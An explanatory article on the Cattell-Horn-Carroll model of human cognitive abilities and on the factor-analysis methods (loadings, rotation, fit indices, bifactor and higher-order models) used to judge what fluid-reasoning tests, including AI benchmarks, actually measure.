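# Cattell-Horn-Carroll factors and what a benchmark of fluid reasoning can be shown to measure

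## The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of cognitive abilities

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model is a classification of human mental abilities. It has three levels: more than eighty narrow abilities at the bottom, somewhere between eight and twenty broad abilities in the middle and, in most versions, one general ability at the top. It is named after three twentieth-century psychologists, Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Researchers gave many tests to many people, looked at which scores rose and fell together, and inferred the abilities that those tests have in common. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow the model. Some makers of AI benchmarks have also borrowed from it, and describe their tests as measures of fluid reasoning, one of its broad abilities.

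### Correlation and Spearman's finding

The raw material of the model is the correlation coefficient, a number between -1 and 1 for how closely two sets of scores go together across a group of people. To calculate it, take each person's distance from the group average on each of the two tests, call these distances *x* and *y*, multiply them, and add up the products for the whole group. Then divide by a term that removes the effect of the tests' units:

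*r* = Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² × Σ*y*²)

Suppose four pupils score 8, 6, 4 and 2 in French and 7, 3, 5 and 1 in mathematics. The averages are 5 and 4, so the distances from the average are 3, 1, -1 and -3 in French and 3, -1, 1 and -3 in mathematics. The products of the paired distances add up to 16, the squared distances in each subject add up to 20, and the correlation is 16/20, or .80. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relation, and -1 would mean a perfect reversal. Adding ten marks to every pupil's mathematics score would not change the correlation, because it depends on how the pupils differ from one another, not on how good they are as a group.

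In his 1904 article *General Intelligence*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman applied this tool to schoolchildren. At one preparatory school, he ranked the boys by their examination results in four subjects, adjusting for age. He then measured the smallest difference in pitch each boy could hear and obtained a ranking of their musical ability. In his results, "English" covers all lessons the school taught in English, including history and geography.

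| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | .83 | | | | |
| English | .78 | .67 | | | |
| Mathematics | .70 | .67 | .64 | | |
| Pitch | .66 | .65 | .54 | .45 | |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | .51 | .40 |

All fifteen of Spearman's correlations are positive. Boys who did well in classics tended not only to do well in French but also to hear finer differences in pitch. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations between scores on different cognitive tests the positive manifold. Spearman's evidence for it was thin, since the pitch figures came from only 22 boys, but a century of testing has repeated the result. In the OECD chapter *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, Kyllonen treats it as holding for any pair of cognitive tests.

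Spearman's explanation was that all intellectual activities draw, in different amounts, on one "common fundamental Function". This idea developed into the general factor, or *g*. Spearman was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He allowed that there might be a group of functions instead of one, and he declined to guess at their nature. He also warned that a correlation is only a tendency. For example, the best musician in the school was a poor scholar.

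Spearman also found that the general factor did not explain everything that similar tests shared. Two Latin papers correlated .66 with each other, two French papers .71, and the Latin papers with the French ones .59. After he corrected for measurement error, what the Latin papers had in common correlated .86 with what the French papers had in common. The square of .86 is .74, so by his reckoning about a quarter of what each pair shared was specific to that pair. The later development of the CHC model is largely about what similar tests share beyond the general factor.

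### How three theories became one name

In 1938 L. L. Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to college students and found seven factors, among them verbal comprehension, number facility, spatial visualisation and reasoning. A factor is an unobserved variable that a researcher infers from the correlations among several tests. Later researchers showed that a hierarchy could include both Thurstone's factors and Spearman's general factor, although Thurstone's list had seemed to refute Spearman. In a hierarchy, a person's score on a test can depend on both the general factor and narrower ones.

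Cattell, a student of Spearman's, had meanwhile come to think that general ability consisted of fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to reason about new and complex situations. Crystallized intelligence is what a person has learned at home, at school and afterwards. *FLUX (Fluid Intelligence Luxembourg)*, a 2025 article on a reasoning test for children, summarises his investment theory, in which fluid intelligence is innate and independent of culture. Children use it to learn, and what they learn becomes crystallized intelligence.

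Evidence from ageing, as well as from correlations, supports the split between fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability begins to fall in early or middle adulthood, while crystallized ability continues to grow as people gain knowledge. Within a group of people, the two still correlate highly. Kyllonen reports one explanation, which broadly fits Cattell's account, that students use reasoning to build their vocabulary.

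Horn wrote his doctorate under Cattell and kept adding to the list of broad abilities. His final version had eight, including visual processing, auditory processing, short-term memory, processing speed and quantitative knowledge, with about eighty narrower abilities beneath them.

For his 1993 book *Human Cognitive Abilities*, Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets that other researchers had accumulated over most of a century. Each dataset was a table of correlations among tests, and he applied a common procedure to all of them. The datasets used different tests and different people, so he had to decide when a factor in one was the same as a factor in another. Kyllonen describes these decisions as informed but subjective. Carroll ended up with a general factor, eight broad factors, and between four and fourteen narrow factors under each broad one.

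Carroll's middle level was very similar to Horn's. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, a 2021 article, reports that the two share essentially the same eight to ten abilities. This agreement is some evidence for those abilities, but weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be, because Horn and Carroll used much the same data and methods.

The merger was a matter of convenience. McGrew (2023), who worked with both Horn and Carroll and helped write the tests, recounts it in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*. In March 1986 Carroll, Horn and the test author Richard Woodcock met in Dallas, and the next edition of Woodcock's test battery, the Woodcock-Johnson, followed Cattell and Horn's scheme. By 1999 one publisher was developing new editions of both the Woodcock-Johnson and the Stanford-Binet, another intelligence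 test. The two teams overlapped and needed a common vocabulary, so Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a joint label.

McGrew compares the result to an arranged marriage. Carroll was annoyed that readers took the label to mean the three theorists had agreed, and Horn was exasperated within months. McGrew now recommends the plural "CHC theories".

### The three strata

Carroll called each level of the hierarchy a stratum, and the strata differ in breadth. A narrow ability, at stratum I, is involved in one kind of task, such as knowing what words mean or remembering which name goes with which face. A broad ability, at stratum II, is involved in a family of such tasks, and the general factor, at stratum III, is involved in nearly all of them. According to Kyllonen's summary, the general factor accounts for 30 to 70 per cent of the differences between people on any given test. A vocabulary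 score therefore reflects general ability, comprehension-knowledge and word knowledge, plus a remainder specific to that test.

The number of broad abilities depends on the version of the model. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) uses about eight. A version from a few years earlier has 17, three of them unconfirmed. Researchers add and divide abilities as evidence comes in. For instance, they used to treat learning new material and retrieving it fluently as one ability, and now count two. The seven below are well established in the literature. The definitions and tests follow Riverside Insights' *Test Descriptions*, the publisher's guide to the current Woodcock-Johnson V, except for the Spelling test, which comes from the third edition.

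| Broad ability | What it covers | Example test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Reasoning, forming concepts and solving problems with unfamiliar material | Concept Formation: state the rule that sets some pictures in a puzzle apart from the rest |
| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc), the current name for crystallized intelligence | The breadth and depth of acquired knowledge, most of it in language, and the ability to express it | Oral Vocabulary: supply a word with the same meaning, or the opposite one |
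| Visual processing (Gv) | Perceiving visual patterns and transforming them in the mind | Block Rotation: pick the two block figures out of five that match a model after a turn |
| Working memory (Gwm) | Keeping information in mind for a short time and manipulating it | Numbers Reversed: hear a string of numbers and say it backwards |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Performing mental tasks quickly while keeping up concentration | Number-Pattern Matching: tap the identical pairs in rows of six numbers for three minutes |
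| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Learned mathematics: symbols, operations, procedures | Number Series: work out the missing number in a sequence |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Knowledge and skill in written language | Spelling: write down words correctly |

Older versions of the model have short-term memory (Gsm) in place of working memory. The change reflects a difference between tasks. Repeating digits in order seems to use a different ability from repeating them backwards, which requires a person to rearrange the digits while remembering them.

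Few tests measure only one ability. Riverside Insights lists Number Series under both fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, and a test of verbal analogies under both fluid reasoning and comprehension-knowledge. Such classifications are partly expert opinion. In *Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations Using Meta-Structural Equation Modeling* (2025), which pools results from many test batteries, three of the researchers sorted the subtests into abilities by consensus, based on earlier research and what each subtest requires.

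Tests do not always group as the CHC model predicts. When McGrew analysed 46 Woodcock-Johnson tests from 1,618 people aged 14 to 19, two number tests that CHC classifies as reasoning grouped with mathematical knowledge instead. A test of following spoken directions loaded on the fluid reasoning factor, which he had not expected.

### Fluid reasoning and the matrix item

Novelty separates fluid reasoning from the other abilities. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* (2023) defines fluid reasoning as deliberate, focused attention to new problems that prior knowledge cannot solve. Whether a problem is new depends as much on the person as on the puzzle. Someone who has practised one type of puzzle for years can do well on it from memory, and such practice or coaching can raise a score without improving fluid reasoning.

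Three narrow abilities make up the core of fluid reasoning in the current model:

- Induction is the ability to look at something and discover the rule that governs it. Concept Formation is a test of induction.
- General sequential reasoning is deduction, the ability to reason step by step from rules or premises already known. In the Analysis-Synthesis test a person learns a key made of coloured squares, then uses it to work out which colours are missing from a puzzle.
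- Quantitative reasoning is either of these with numbers and mathematical relations as the material. One classic test presents an arithmetic word problem and asks only which operations would solve it.

Carroll's 1993 list had a fourth entry, speed of reasoning. Reasoning tests can use words, numbers or shapes, so a syllogism and a puzzle with coloured tiles may both test deduction.

The best-known test of induction is Raven's Progressive Matrices, and many later tests copy its format. A typical item is a three-by-three grid with a small drawing in every cell except the bottom right one. For example, the top row might contain one circle, then two circles, then three. The middle row might have one, two and three squares, and the bottom row one triangle, two triangles and a blank. The possible answers below the grid might include three squares, two triangles and three triangles.

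To solve the item, a person has to notice that the number of shapes grows by one from left to right and that the kind of shape changes from row to row. Together, these rules give three triangles as the answer. Each wrong answer satisfies one rule and breaks the other, so a person who has found only one rule can easily choose a wrong answer. Harder items use more rules or less obvious ones. For example, the third drawing in a row might contain only the lines that appear in just one of the first two. In the Woodcock-Johnson V version, early items have a two-by-two grid, later items have a three-by-three grid, and every item has four answer choices.

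Solving a matrix problem requires no knowledge of history or vocabulary, so testers regard matrices as a good measure of fluid reasoning. Test-takers must still see and compare the shapes, so the task also involves some visual processing.

### Horn against the general factor, Carroll for it

Horn and Carroll agreed on the broad abilities in the middle of the hierarchy but disagreed about the general factor at the top. Horn considered the general factor a statistical abstraction that corresponded to no ability or mechanism in the brain, and the highest level of his model is a set of correlated broad abilities. Carroll kept the general factor and thought it might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information.

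In 2003 Carroll tried to answer Horn with two analyses of the Woodcock-Johnson, one of 16 tests and one of 29. A strong general factor appeared in both. Carroll argued that it was the same factor each time, although the broad factors beneath it differed. This is a fairly weak answer, since both sets of tests came from the same battery.

Carroll was also less certain about the general factor than people who cite him tend to assume. McGrew collects several passages from Carroll's later work in which he concedes that the factor might be a "mathematical artifact" and that nobody had yet shown it to be a true ability. McGrew separates psychometric *g*, the factor that comes out of the calculation, from theoretical *g*, the still unidentified brain mechanism that would produce it. Horn and Carroll could both accept psychometric *g*, but they disagreed about theoretical *g*.

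Cattell took a position between them, proposing several general capacities (fluid reasoning, memory, retrieval fluency and speed) instead of one. Researchers also dispute whether fluid reasoning and the general factor are the same thing, and that dispute has its own evidence.

### The case against CHC scores

A psychologist who uses CHC to score a test reports a score for each broad ability as well as an overall IQ. If a child scores low on working memory and high on comprehension-knowledge, a school may read the gap as a sign of a specific learning disability. The psychologist Gary Canivez and several co-workers think this practice should stop. Canivez and Eric Youngstrom set out their challenge in a 2019 special issue of *Applied Measurement in Education*.

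McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, summarise the group's position, which they oppose. The group holds that the overall score measures the general factor reliably and predicts important outcomes, while the broad scores are too unreliable to use for individuals and add almost nothing to the prediction.

The numbers behind the objection come mostly from bifactor models, in which each test loads directly on the general factor and also on a group factor such as fluid reasoning. A loading is the strength of the link between a test and a factor. The group factor explains only differences in scores that the general factor does not, and these are often small. In McGrew's bifactor analysis of the 46 tests, 35 load .50 or more on the general factor. Analysis-Synthesis, a test designed to measure fluid reasoning, loads .18 on the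 fluid reasoning factor, which therefore accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences in its scores.

McGrew and colleagues reply that the critics find a dominant general factor because their methods assume one from the start. They contrast this with work by Timothy Keith, Matthew Reynolds and their colleagues, who use a higher-order model, in which the general factor affects test scores only through the broad abilities. That group has found that some broad abilities help predict achievement in particular school subjects even after general ability is accounted for.

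McGrew and colleagues do not expect more factor analysis to settle the matter, because both groups seem to them entrenched in their methods. They instead used network analysis, which has no common factors, to analyze the scores of 9-to-19-year-olds on the fourth Woodcock-Johnson. Each test is a point in the network, and the line between two points represents the correlation between those tests when all the others are held constant. The results supported the main CHC broad abilities, and working memory and control of attention appeared to be central.

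This is decent evidence that the broad abilities are more than what is left over after accounting for the general factor. It is much weaker evidence against the practical complaint, because a broad score typically rests on two subtests, and a network built from a large sample doesn't show whether two subtests can measure one child precisely enough to act on. McGrew and colleagues admit that nobody has settled how much the broad scores must add to prediction to be worth reporting.

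Another criticism is that the evidence for CHC is circular, because test developers used the theory to design the Woodcock-Johnson and then used Woodcock-Johnson data to confirm the theory. McGrew grants that this criticism was fair in the early years but considers it moot now. He points to an analysis of more than 3,900 people and six batteries, in which 65 of 66 subtests fell where CHC predicts. This weakens the criticism, but perhaps less than he thinks, because by his own account most major intelligence tests are now based on CHC, and batteries based on a theory will tend to produce results that agree with it.

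CHC also has rival models. Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard proposed one in 2005, with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation factors under the general factor, and it fits some datasets slightly better than CHC does. Johnson does not claim to have found the true structure of the mind either. Kyllonen quotes her complaint that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it".

### What the factors describe

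A factor summarizes how people differ. If everyone in a group reasoned equally well, their scores on reasoning tests would differ only because of error and influences specific to each test. The analysis would then show no fluid reasoning factor, even though everyone in the group could reason.

Conversely, a factor may appear with no single faculty behind it. Spearman illustrated how loose the link between factor and faculty can be with the example of two men whose fortunes rise and fall together because both own shares in the same company. An observer could tell that the men have something in common, but would learn very little about either man's affairs. Similarly, good schooling might improve children's vocabulary and arithmetic by separate routes, and the two scores would correlate.

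Godfrey Thomson made a more general version of the point in 1916. In his model, the mind has many small connections, and each test draws on a sample of them. Any two samples overlap somewhat, so all the tests correlate positively, and factor analysis produces a general factor even though the model contains no general ability. More recent network theories lead to a similar conclusion by other means. McGrew and colleagues compare the general factor to an engine's horsepower, a useful number that results from the fuel, ignition and cooling systems working together but is not itself a part of the engine.

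The factors may be parts of a mind, but correlations between people cannot establish that they are. Carroll thought that tests that did not correlate, or that loaded on different factors, probably involved different processes, but he was much slower to conclude that tests loading on the same factor involved the same processes. Two tests can both load on fluid reasoning because the people who do well on one tend to do well on the other, even if people solve the two tests in quite different ways.

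## How factor loadings are estimated

Researchers can't observe factor loadings directly, so they estimate them from the correlations between people's test scores, using assumptions about how scores arise. The calculation is a single line for one factor and three tests, but dozens of tests and several factors require a computer and a series of choices. Some of those choices change the loadings without changing how well they fit the data.

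### The factor model

The assumption is that a person's score on a test is a weighted sum of that person's standing on a few factors, plus a remainder. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it compactly:

x = Lf + e

Here x lists one person's scores, one for each test, and f lists the person's standing on each factor. L is the table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor, and e is the part of each test score that the factors don't explain. The tests and factors are all standardized, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the group.

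Take a test of verbal analogies that loads .6 on fluid reasoning and .3 on comprehension-knowledge. Its row of the equation is:

score = .6 × Gf + .3 × Gc + remainder

Someone one standard deviation above average in fluid reasoning and average in comprehension-knowledge should score about .6 standard deviations above average on the analogies. The loadings are the same for everybody, while the factor scores and the remainders differ from person to person.

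Researchers usually also assume that the remainders don't correlate with the factors or with one another. This is a strong assumption because it makes the factors the only reason any two tests in the battery correlate. The model also treats the factors as the causes of the scores, as van der Eijk and Rose (2015) point out in *Risky Business*, but the calculation doesn't test whether they are. Thomson's overlapping samples of mental connections could produce the same correlations, and so the same loadings.

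### One factor and three tests

Dunson and Crainiceanu (2026), in *Tutorial for Bayesian Factor Models*, derive the loadings for the simplest useful case. Write λ₁ and λ₂ for the loadings of two tests on a single factor:

x₁ = λ₁f + e₁

x₂ = λ₂f + e₂

When scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the average of x₁ × x₂ across the group. Multiplying out the right-hand sides gives four terms: λ₁λ₂f², λ₁fe₂, λ₂fe₁ and e₁e₂. The last three average zero, because the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to each other. The average of f² is 1, because the factor is in standard units too. That leaves:

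r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

So the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A test in standard units has a standard deviation of 1, so its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is also 1. The same working, applied to one test multiplied by itself, gives 1 = λ² + unique variance. The squared loading is therefore the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. The rest, the unique variance, combines error with skills that no other test in the battery requires.

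Suppose three tests have correlations of .56 (tests 1 and 2), .48 (tests 1 and 3) and .42 (tests 2 and 3). Multiplying the two correlations that involve test 1 gives λ₁² × λ₂λ₃, and dividing by the third removes λ₂λ₃:

λ₁ = √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃) = √(.56 × .48 / .42) = √.64 = .8

Test 2 must then load .56/.8 = .7, and test 3 must load .48/.8 = .6. The unique variances are .36, .51 and .64. Reversing the sign of all three loadings would fit the correlations equally well, so researchers choose the direction in which a high factor score means good performance.

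Three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, so the one-factor model can hardly fail with three tests. A fourth test makes failure possible. If it loads .5, the model predicts correlations of .40, .35 and .30 with the others. If it correlates .50 with test 3 instead of .30, those two tests share something that the single factor does not explain.

Different sets of real correlations never give exactly the same loading. In Spearman's table of school results, the loading for classics is .98 when estimated from its correlations with French and English, .93 from those with mathematics and music, and 1.02 from those with pitch and music. A loading above 1 is impossible here, because it would require a negative unique variance. The likely cause is sampling error in the small set of pitch figures. Modern programs find the set of loadings whose products come closest to all the correlations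 at once, rather than relying on any one trio of tests. Impossible values still occur, usually as a sign that the model is wrong or the data are too limited. When Ilić and Gignac (2024) fitted a CHC-style hierarchy to AI benchmark scores in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, two of their broad factors had negative variances, and they had to abandon the hierarchy.

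### Exploratory analysis

In an exploratory factor analysis, the researcher does not decide beforehand which tests belong to which factor. The analysis starts with a table of correlations between the tests. Suppose 500 people take three reasoning tests and three vocabulary tests. Any two tests of the same kind correlate .58, and any reasoning test correlates .40 with any vocabulary test. Real correlations are less uniform, but this simple example shows what each step does.

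Van der Eijk and Rose simulated 2,400 sets of questionnaire answers that all depended on a single factor, and standard factor-analysis procedures very often found more than one. Skewed scores are a known cause. If scores on some items bunch at the top of the scale and scores on others bunch at the bottom, the items can separate into "difficulty factors" unrelated to their content. Very easy and very hard tests of the same ability differ in this way.

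The usual methods for choosing the number of factors rely on eigenvalues, which divide the total variance of the tests among independent directions, from the largest share to the smallest. Eigenvalues add up to the number of tests; in the example, 3.36, .96 and four of .42 add up to 6. An old rule, still the default in popular software, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should explain at least as much variance as one test. Methodologists almost unanimously reject this rule because even unrelated tests correlate a little by chance in any sample, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1.

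Horn proposed a better method in 1965, parallel analysis. It works as follows:

1. Generate random scores for the same number of people and tests, with no real correlation between the tests.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of the random scores, and repeat the process many times.
3. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the largest random ones, the second with the second, and so on.
4. Keep factors until a real eigenvalue fails to beat its random counterparts.

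According to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), Horn compared each eigenvalue with the average of those from random data, while later users often require it to exceed 95 per cent of them. Many also shuffle the real scores instead of generating new ones. They shuffle each test's scores separately among the people, which keeps the scores but destroys the correlations between tests.

The choice of method can change how many factors are kept. In *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5*, a study of an Arabic personality questionnaire, the fifth eigenvalue was 1.09, which is above the old rule's cutoff of 1 but below the 1.33 required by parallel analysis. The researchers still extracted five factors because the theory behind the questionnaire has five and a model based on it had fitted acceptably. The two methods also give different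 results for a second factor in a set of six AI benchmarks, where *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an eigenvalue of 1.49 against a parallel analysis threshold of 1.92.

Parallel analysis can also find too few factors. In the six-test example, the second eigenvalue is .96, while the second-largest of six random eigenvalues averages slightly above 1. Parallel analysis would therefore keep one factor, even though the reasoning and vocabulary tests clearly form two groups. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls this "shadowing", because a very strong factor can hide weaker ones. Mental tests nearly always have a strong general factor, so a one-factor result from parallel analysis is weak evidence that there are no broad abilities beneath it. Newer methods simulate data with known numbers of factors and look for the best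 match to the real data. Goretzko and Ruscio (2023), in *The comparison data forest*, report that these are the most accurate so far.

A researcher should also check what a one-factor solution leaves unexplained. In the example, the best single factor has loadings of about .69 and predicts a correlation of .47 for every pair of tests. This prediction is .11 too low for pairs of the same kind and .07 too high for the other pairs, which is a good reason to try two factors.

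**Extraction.** The program then finds the loadings on two factors that best reproduce the correlations. If the factors are uncorrelated, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. In the example, every test loads .70 on the first factor. On the second, the reasoning tests load .30 and the vocabulary tests load -.30. The predicted correlation is therefore .49 + .09 = .58 between two reasoning tests and .49 - .09 = .40 between a reasoning test and a vocabulary test, which exactly matches the correlations in the example.

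Other sets of loadings would predict the same correlations. With two factors, each test can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two loadings. The predicted correlations depend only on the points' distances from the origin and the angles between them, so rotating the axes about the origin changes the loadings without affecting the correlations. Infinitely many rotations are possible, and the data give no reason to prefer one, so the researcher picks one that is easy to interpret. The usual guide is Thurstone's "simple structure", in which each test has high loadings on few factors and loadings near zero on the others.

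An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique rotation allows them to correlate. All three solutions below reproduce the example's correlations equally well.

| | Reasoning tests, factors 1 and 2 | Vocabulary tests, factors 1 and 2 | Correlation between the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | .70 and .30 | .70 and -.30 | 0 |
| Orthogonal rotation | .71 and .28 | .28 and .71 | 0 |
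| Oblique rotation | .76 and 0 | 0 and .76 | .69 |

Before rotation, everything loads on a general factor, much as Spearman would have expected, and a second factor contrasts reasoning with vocabulary. The orthogonal rotation gives two separate abilities and no general factor, as in Thurstone's 1938 results. The oblique solution is the simplest to read, and the general factor reappears in it as the .69 correlation between the two abilities. *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes* (2010) recommends oblique rotation partly because correlated factors can reveal a higher-order factor that an orthogonal rotation would hide. Much of the early disagreement over whether general intelligence exists was between people looking at equivalent tables of loadings.

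### Confirmatory analysis and fit

In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first uses theory or earlier results to specify how many factors there are, which tests may load on which factor and whether the factors may correlate. All other loadings are fixed at zero. The program estimates the permitted loadings, and the researcher checks whether the correlations predicted by the model are close enough to the observed ones. If enough loadings are fixed at zero, the factors cannot be rotated.

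Measuring how closely predicted correlations match observed ones starts with a statistic called chi-square (χ²), which grows with the gap between them and with the number of people. As a strict test it is nearly useless in large samples, where trivial gaps are enough to reject a model. Most researchers therefore report fit indices. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner, 2023) gives formulas for the common ones. In the first two below, *df* (degrees of freedom) is the number of correlations minus the number of quantities the program estimated from them, *N* is the number of people, and any negative difference counts as zero.

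- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is √[(χ² - *df*) / (*df* × (*N* - 1))]. It measures misfit per degree of freedom, and 0 is the best value.
- The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 - (χ² - *df*) / (χ²₀ - *df*₀), where the zeros mark a baseline model in which no tests correlate. A CFI of 1 means that the proposed model removes all of the baseline's misfit.
- The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical size of the gap between an observed and a predicted correlation. To calculate it, square the gaps, average them and take the square root. The average includes each test's own variance, where the gap is normally zero.

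Suppose a researcher wrongly fits a one-factor model to the six tests. Subtracting the 6 loadings from the 15 correlations leaves 9 degrees of freedom. With 500 people, χ² is about 158 for this model and about 1,147 for the baseline model, which has 15 degrees of freedom. The RMSEA is then √(149/4,491) ≈ .18, the CFI is 1 - 149/1,132 ≈ .87, and the SRMR is .075.

Most researchers judge such numbers by cutoffs that Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler published in 1999: a CFI of at least .95, an RMSEA of at most .06 and an SRMR of at most .08. The one-factor model fails the first two and passes the third. Halving all the correlations, as shorter and less reliable tests might do, leaves the two groups of tests as distinct as before, with their factors still correlating .69. But the one-factor model, though still wrong, now passes all three cutoffs, with a CFI of .955, an RMSEA of .054 and an SRMR of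 .037.

Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, show with a large simulation that this is a general problem. The indices depend on sample size, the number of tests, the size of the loadings and the estimation method, as well as on errors in the model. Hu and Bentler based their cutoffs on simulations of three factors with five measures each, and those cutoffs are unreliable under very different conditions. Groskurth and colleagues recommend deriving cutoffs from simulated data that resemble one's own. In *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA*, cutoffs derived this way often differ from the conventional ones.

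Many published models fail to meet even the conventional standards for fit. Goretzko and colleagues collected 1,011 confirmatory models from 221 studies in one assessment journal, and 36 per cent of the models had an RMSEA above .08. In 91 per cent, each measure could load on only one factor. This is often unrealistic for cognitive tests. For example, a number series test draws on both reasoning and mathematical knowledge.

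### Higher-order and bifactor models

Correlated broad factors can be analysed in the same way as correlated tests. If three broad factors correlate .56, .48 and .42, the three-test formula gives them loadings of .8, .7 and .6 on a general factor above them. This is the higher-order model, in which the general factor affects test scores only through the broad factors.

Its loadings multiply along the path. Take a matrix test that loads .8 on fluid reasoning, where fluid reasoning loads .9 on *g*:

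- The test's loading on *g* is .8 × .9 = .72, and .72² is .52. So 52 per cent of the test's variance is due to *g*.
- *g* explains .9² = .81 of the variance in fluid reasoning and leaves .19. Since fluid reasoning explains .8² = .64 of the test's variance, the part that is due to fluid reasoning apart from *g* is .64 × .19, or 12 per cent.
- The remaining 36 per cent is unique.

This split is known as the Schmid-Leiman decomposition. It affects how to interpret low group-factor loadings in bifactor models, such as the .18 for Analysis-Synthesis in McGrew's analysis. The group factor in these models is closer to the part of fluid reasoning that *g* does not explain than to fluid reasoning as a whole. The matrix test loads .8 on fluid reasoning, but it would load only .35 (the square root of .12) on that part.

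*The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* explains that in a higher-order model, *g* affects tests only through the broad abilities, so the ratio of variance from *g* to variance from the remainder of a broad ability must be the same for all tests of that ability. In the example, *g* must account for 81 per cent of the variance that fluid reasoning explains in any test, and the remainder of fluid reasoning for 19 per cent. A weaker test that loads .6 on fluid reasoning would have 29 per cent of its variance from *g* and 7 per cent from the remainder, the same ratio. A bifactor model drops this constraint and estimates each test's loadings on *g* and on its group factor separately. The higher-order model is a special case of the bifactor model, so the bifactor model can never have a larger χ².

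Bifactor models fit better than higher-order models in more than 90 per cent of published comparisons on mental test batteries, even after penalties for their extra loadings. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, tested three possible reasons. They simulated 3,000 datasets based on the Wechsler adult intelligence test, 1,000 each from a bifactor model, a higher-order model and a network in which the subtests influence one another directly. When the higher-order model was true, the standard test wrongly selected the bifactor model in 5.9 per cent of cases, close to the intended 5 per cent, so the statistics do not seem biased. When the network was true, the bifactor model fitted better than the higher-order model every time, although both were wrong.

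Kan and colleagues favour the network explanation, because a true bifactor model should fit real data almost perfectly and published ones do not. They acknowledge that their simulation can't rule out a higher-order structure with a few extra loadings that nobody has included. They also describe an earlier simulation in which omitting small loadings of that kind was enough to make the bifactor model fit better. The bifactor model's record of better fit is therefore good evidence that the fixed proportions are too strict, but poor evidence that *g* acts on each test directly. The model is also harder to interpret, because once the proportions are free, its general factor is no longer the *g* of the higher-order model and its group factors are no longer simply the remainders of the broad abilities.

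### Principal components

Many researchers use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis, and van der Eijk and Rose note that people often confuse the two. Karl Pearson introduced principal components in 1901, three years before Spearman's article. A principal component is a sum of the test scores, weighted to capture as much of their total variance as possible, whereas a factor has to explain only the variance the tests share.

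Principal components analysis differs from factor analysis in how it treats the remainder, e. Kearns shows that it amounts to a factor model in which e is zero, so error and test-specific skill count as part of the ability and the loadings are higher. If three tests all correlate .30 with one another, a common factor has loadings of √.30, or .55, and explains 30 per cent of their variance. The first principal component has loadings of .73 and explains 53 per cent. Even if the tests did not correlate at all, the first component would explain a third of the variance, although there would be no shared variance for a common factor to explain.

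With thirty such tests, the component loadings fall to .57 and the choice of method hardly matters. It matters most for small batteries, and some studies of AI models extract components from fewer than ten benchmarks.

### How many tests and how many people

A single correlation cannot determine two loadings. If two tests correlate .56, they might load .8 and .7 on their common factor, or .75 each, or 1 and .56. A factor therefore needs at least three tests unless it correlates with other factors in the model. In that case two can be enough, but *Dimensions of cognition, behaviour, and mental health in struggling learners* cites a rule that accepts two tests only in large samples.

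The tests must also vary. Three sets of matrix puzzles would produce a strong factor with high loadings, but it would combine fluid reasoning with skill at matrices, and nothing in the correlations could separate them. If a verbal syllogism test and a number test are added, the tests no longer all share skill at matrices, so it will appear as unique variance, or as a small factor of its own if there are still several matrix tests. A narrow battery can inflate a general factor in the same way. Ilić and Gignac, whose benchmarks included no spatial tests, acknowledge that this may have happened in their analysis.

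The sample has to be large because errors in the correlations carry over into the loadings. With 100 people, an observed correlation of .50 is compatible with a true value from about .34 to .63. With 1,000 people, the range is .45 to .55. With 22 people, as in Spearman's pitch data, an observed correlation of .40 could reflect a true value of .70 or of zero. Dividing by a correlation this uncertain, as the three-test formula requires, can give almost any loading. Of the models that Goretzko and colleagues reviewed, 63 per cent had samples of more than 400 people, and a quarter had more than 1,000.

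### Loadings as evidence of what a test measures

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the intended ability. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological qualities that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. The two main kinds of evidence are convergent, a high correlation with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant, a lower correlation with tests of other abilities. A test needs both. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks that correlate no more with each other than with a geography quiz, so there is no reason to say that what they measure, if anything, is mathematics.

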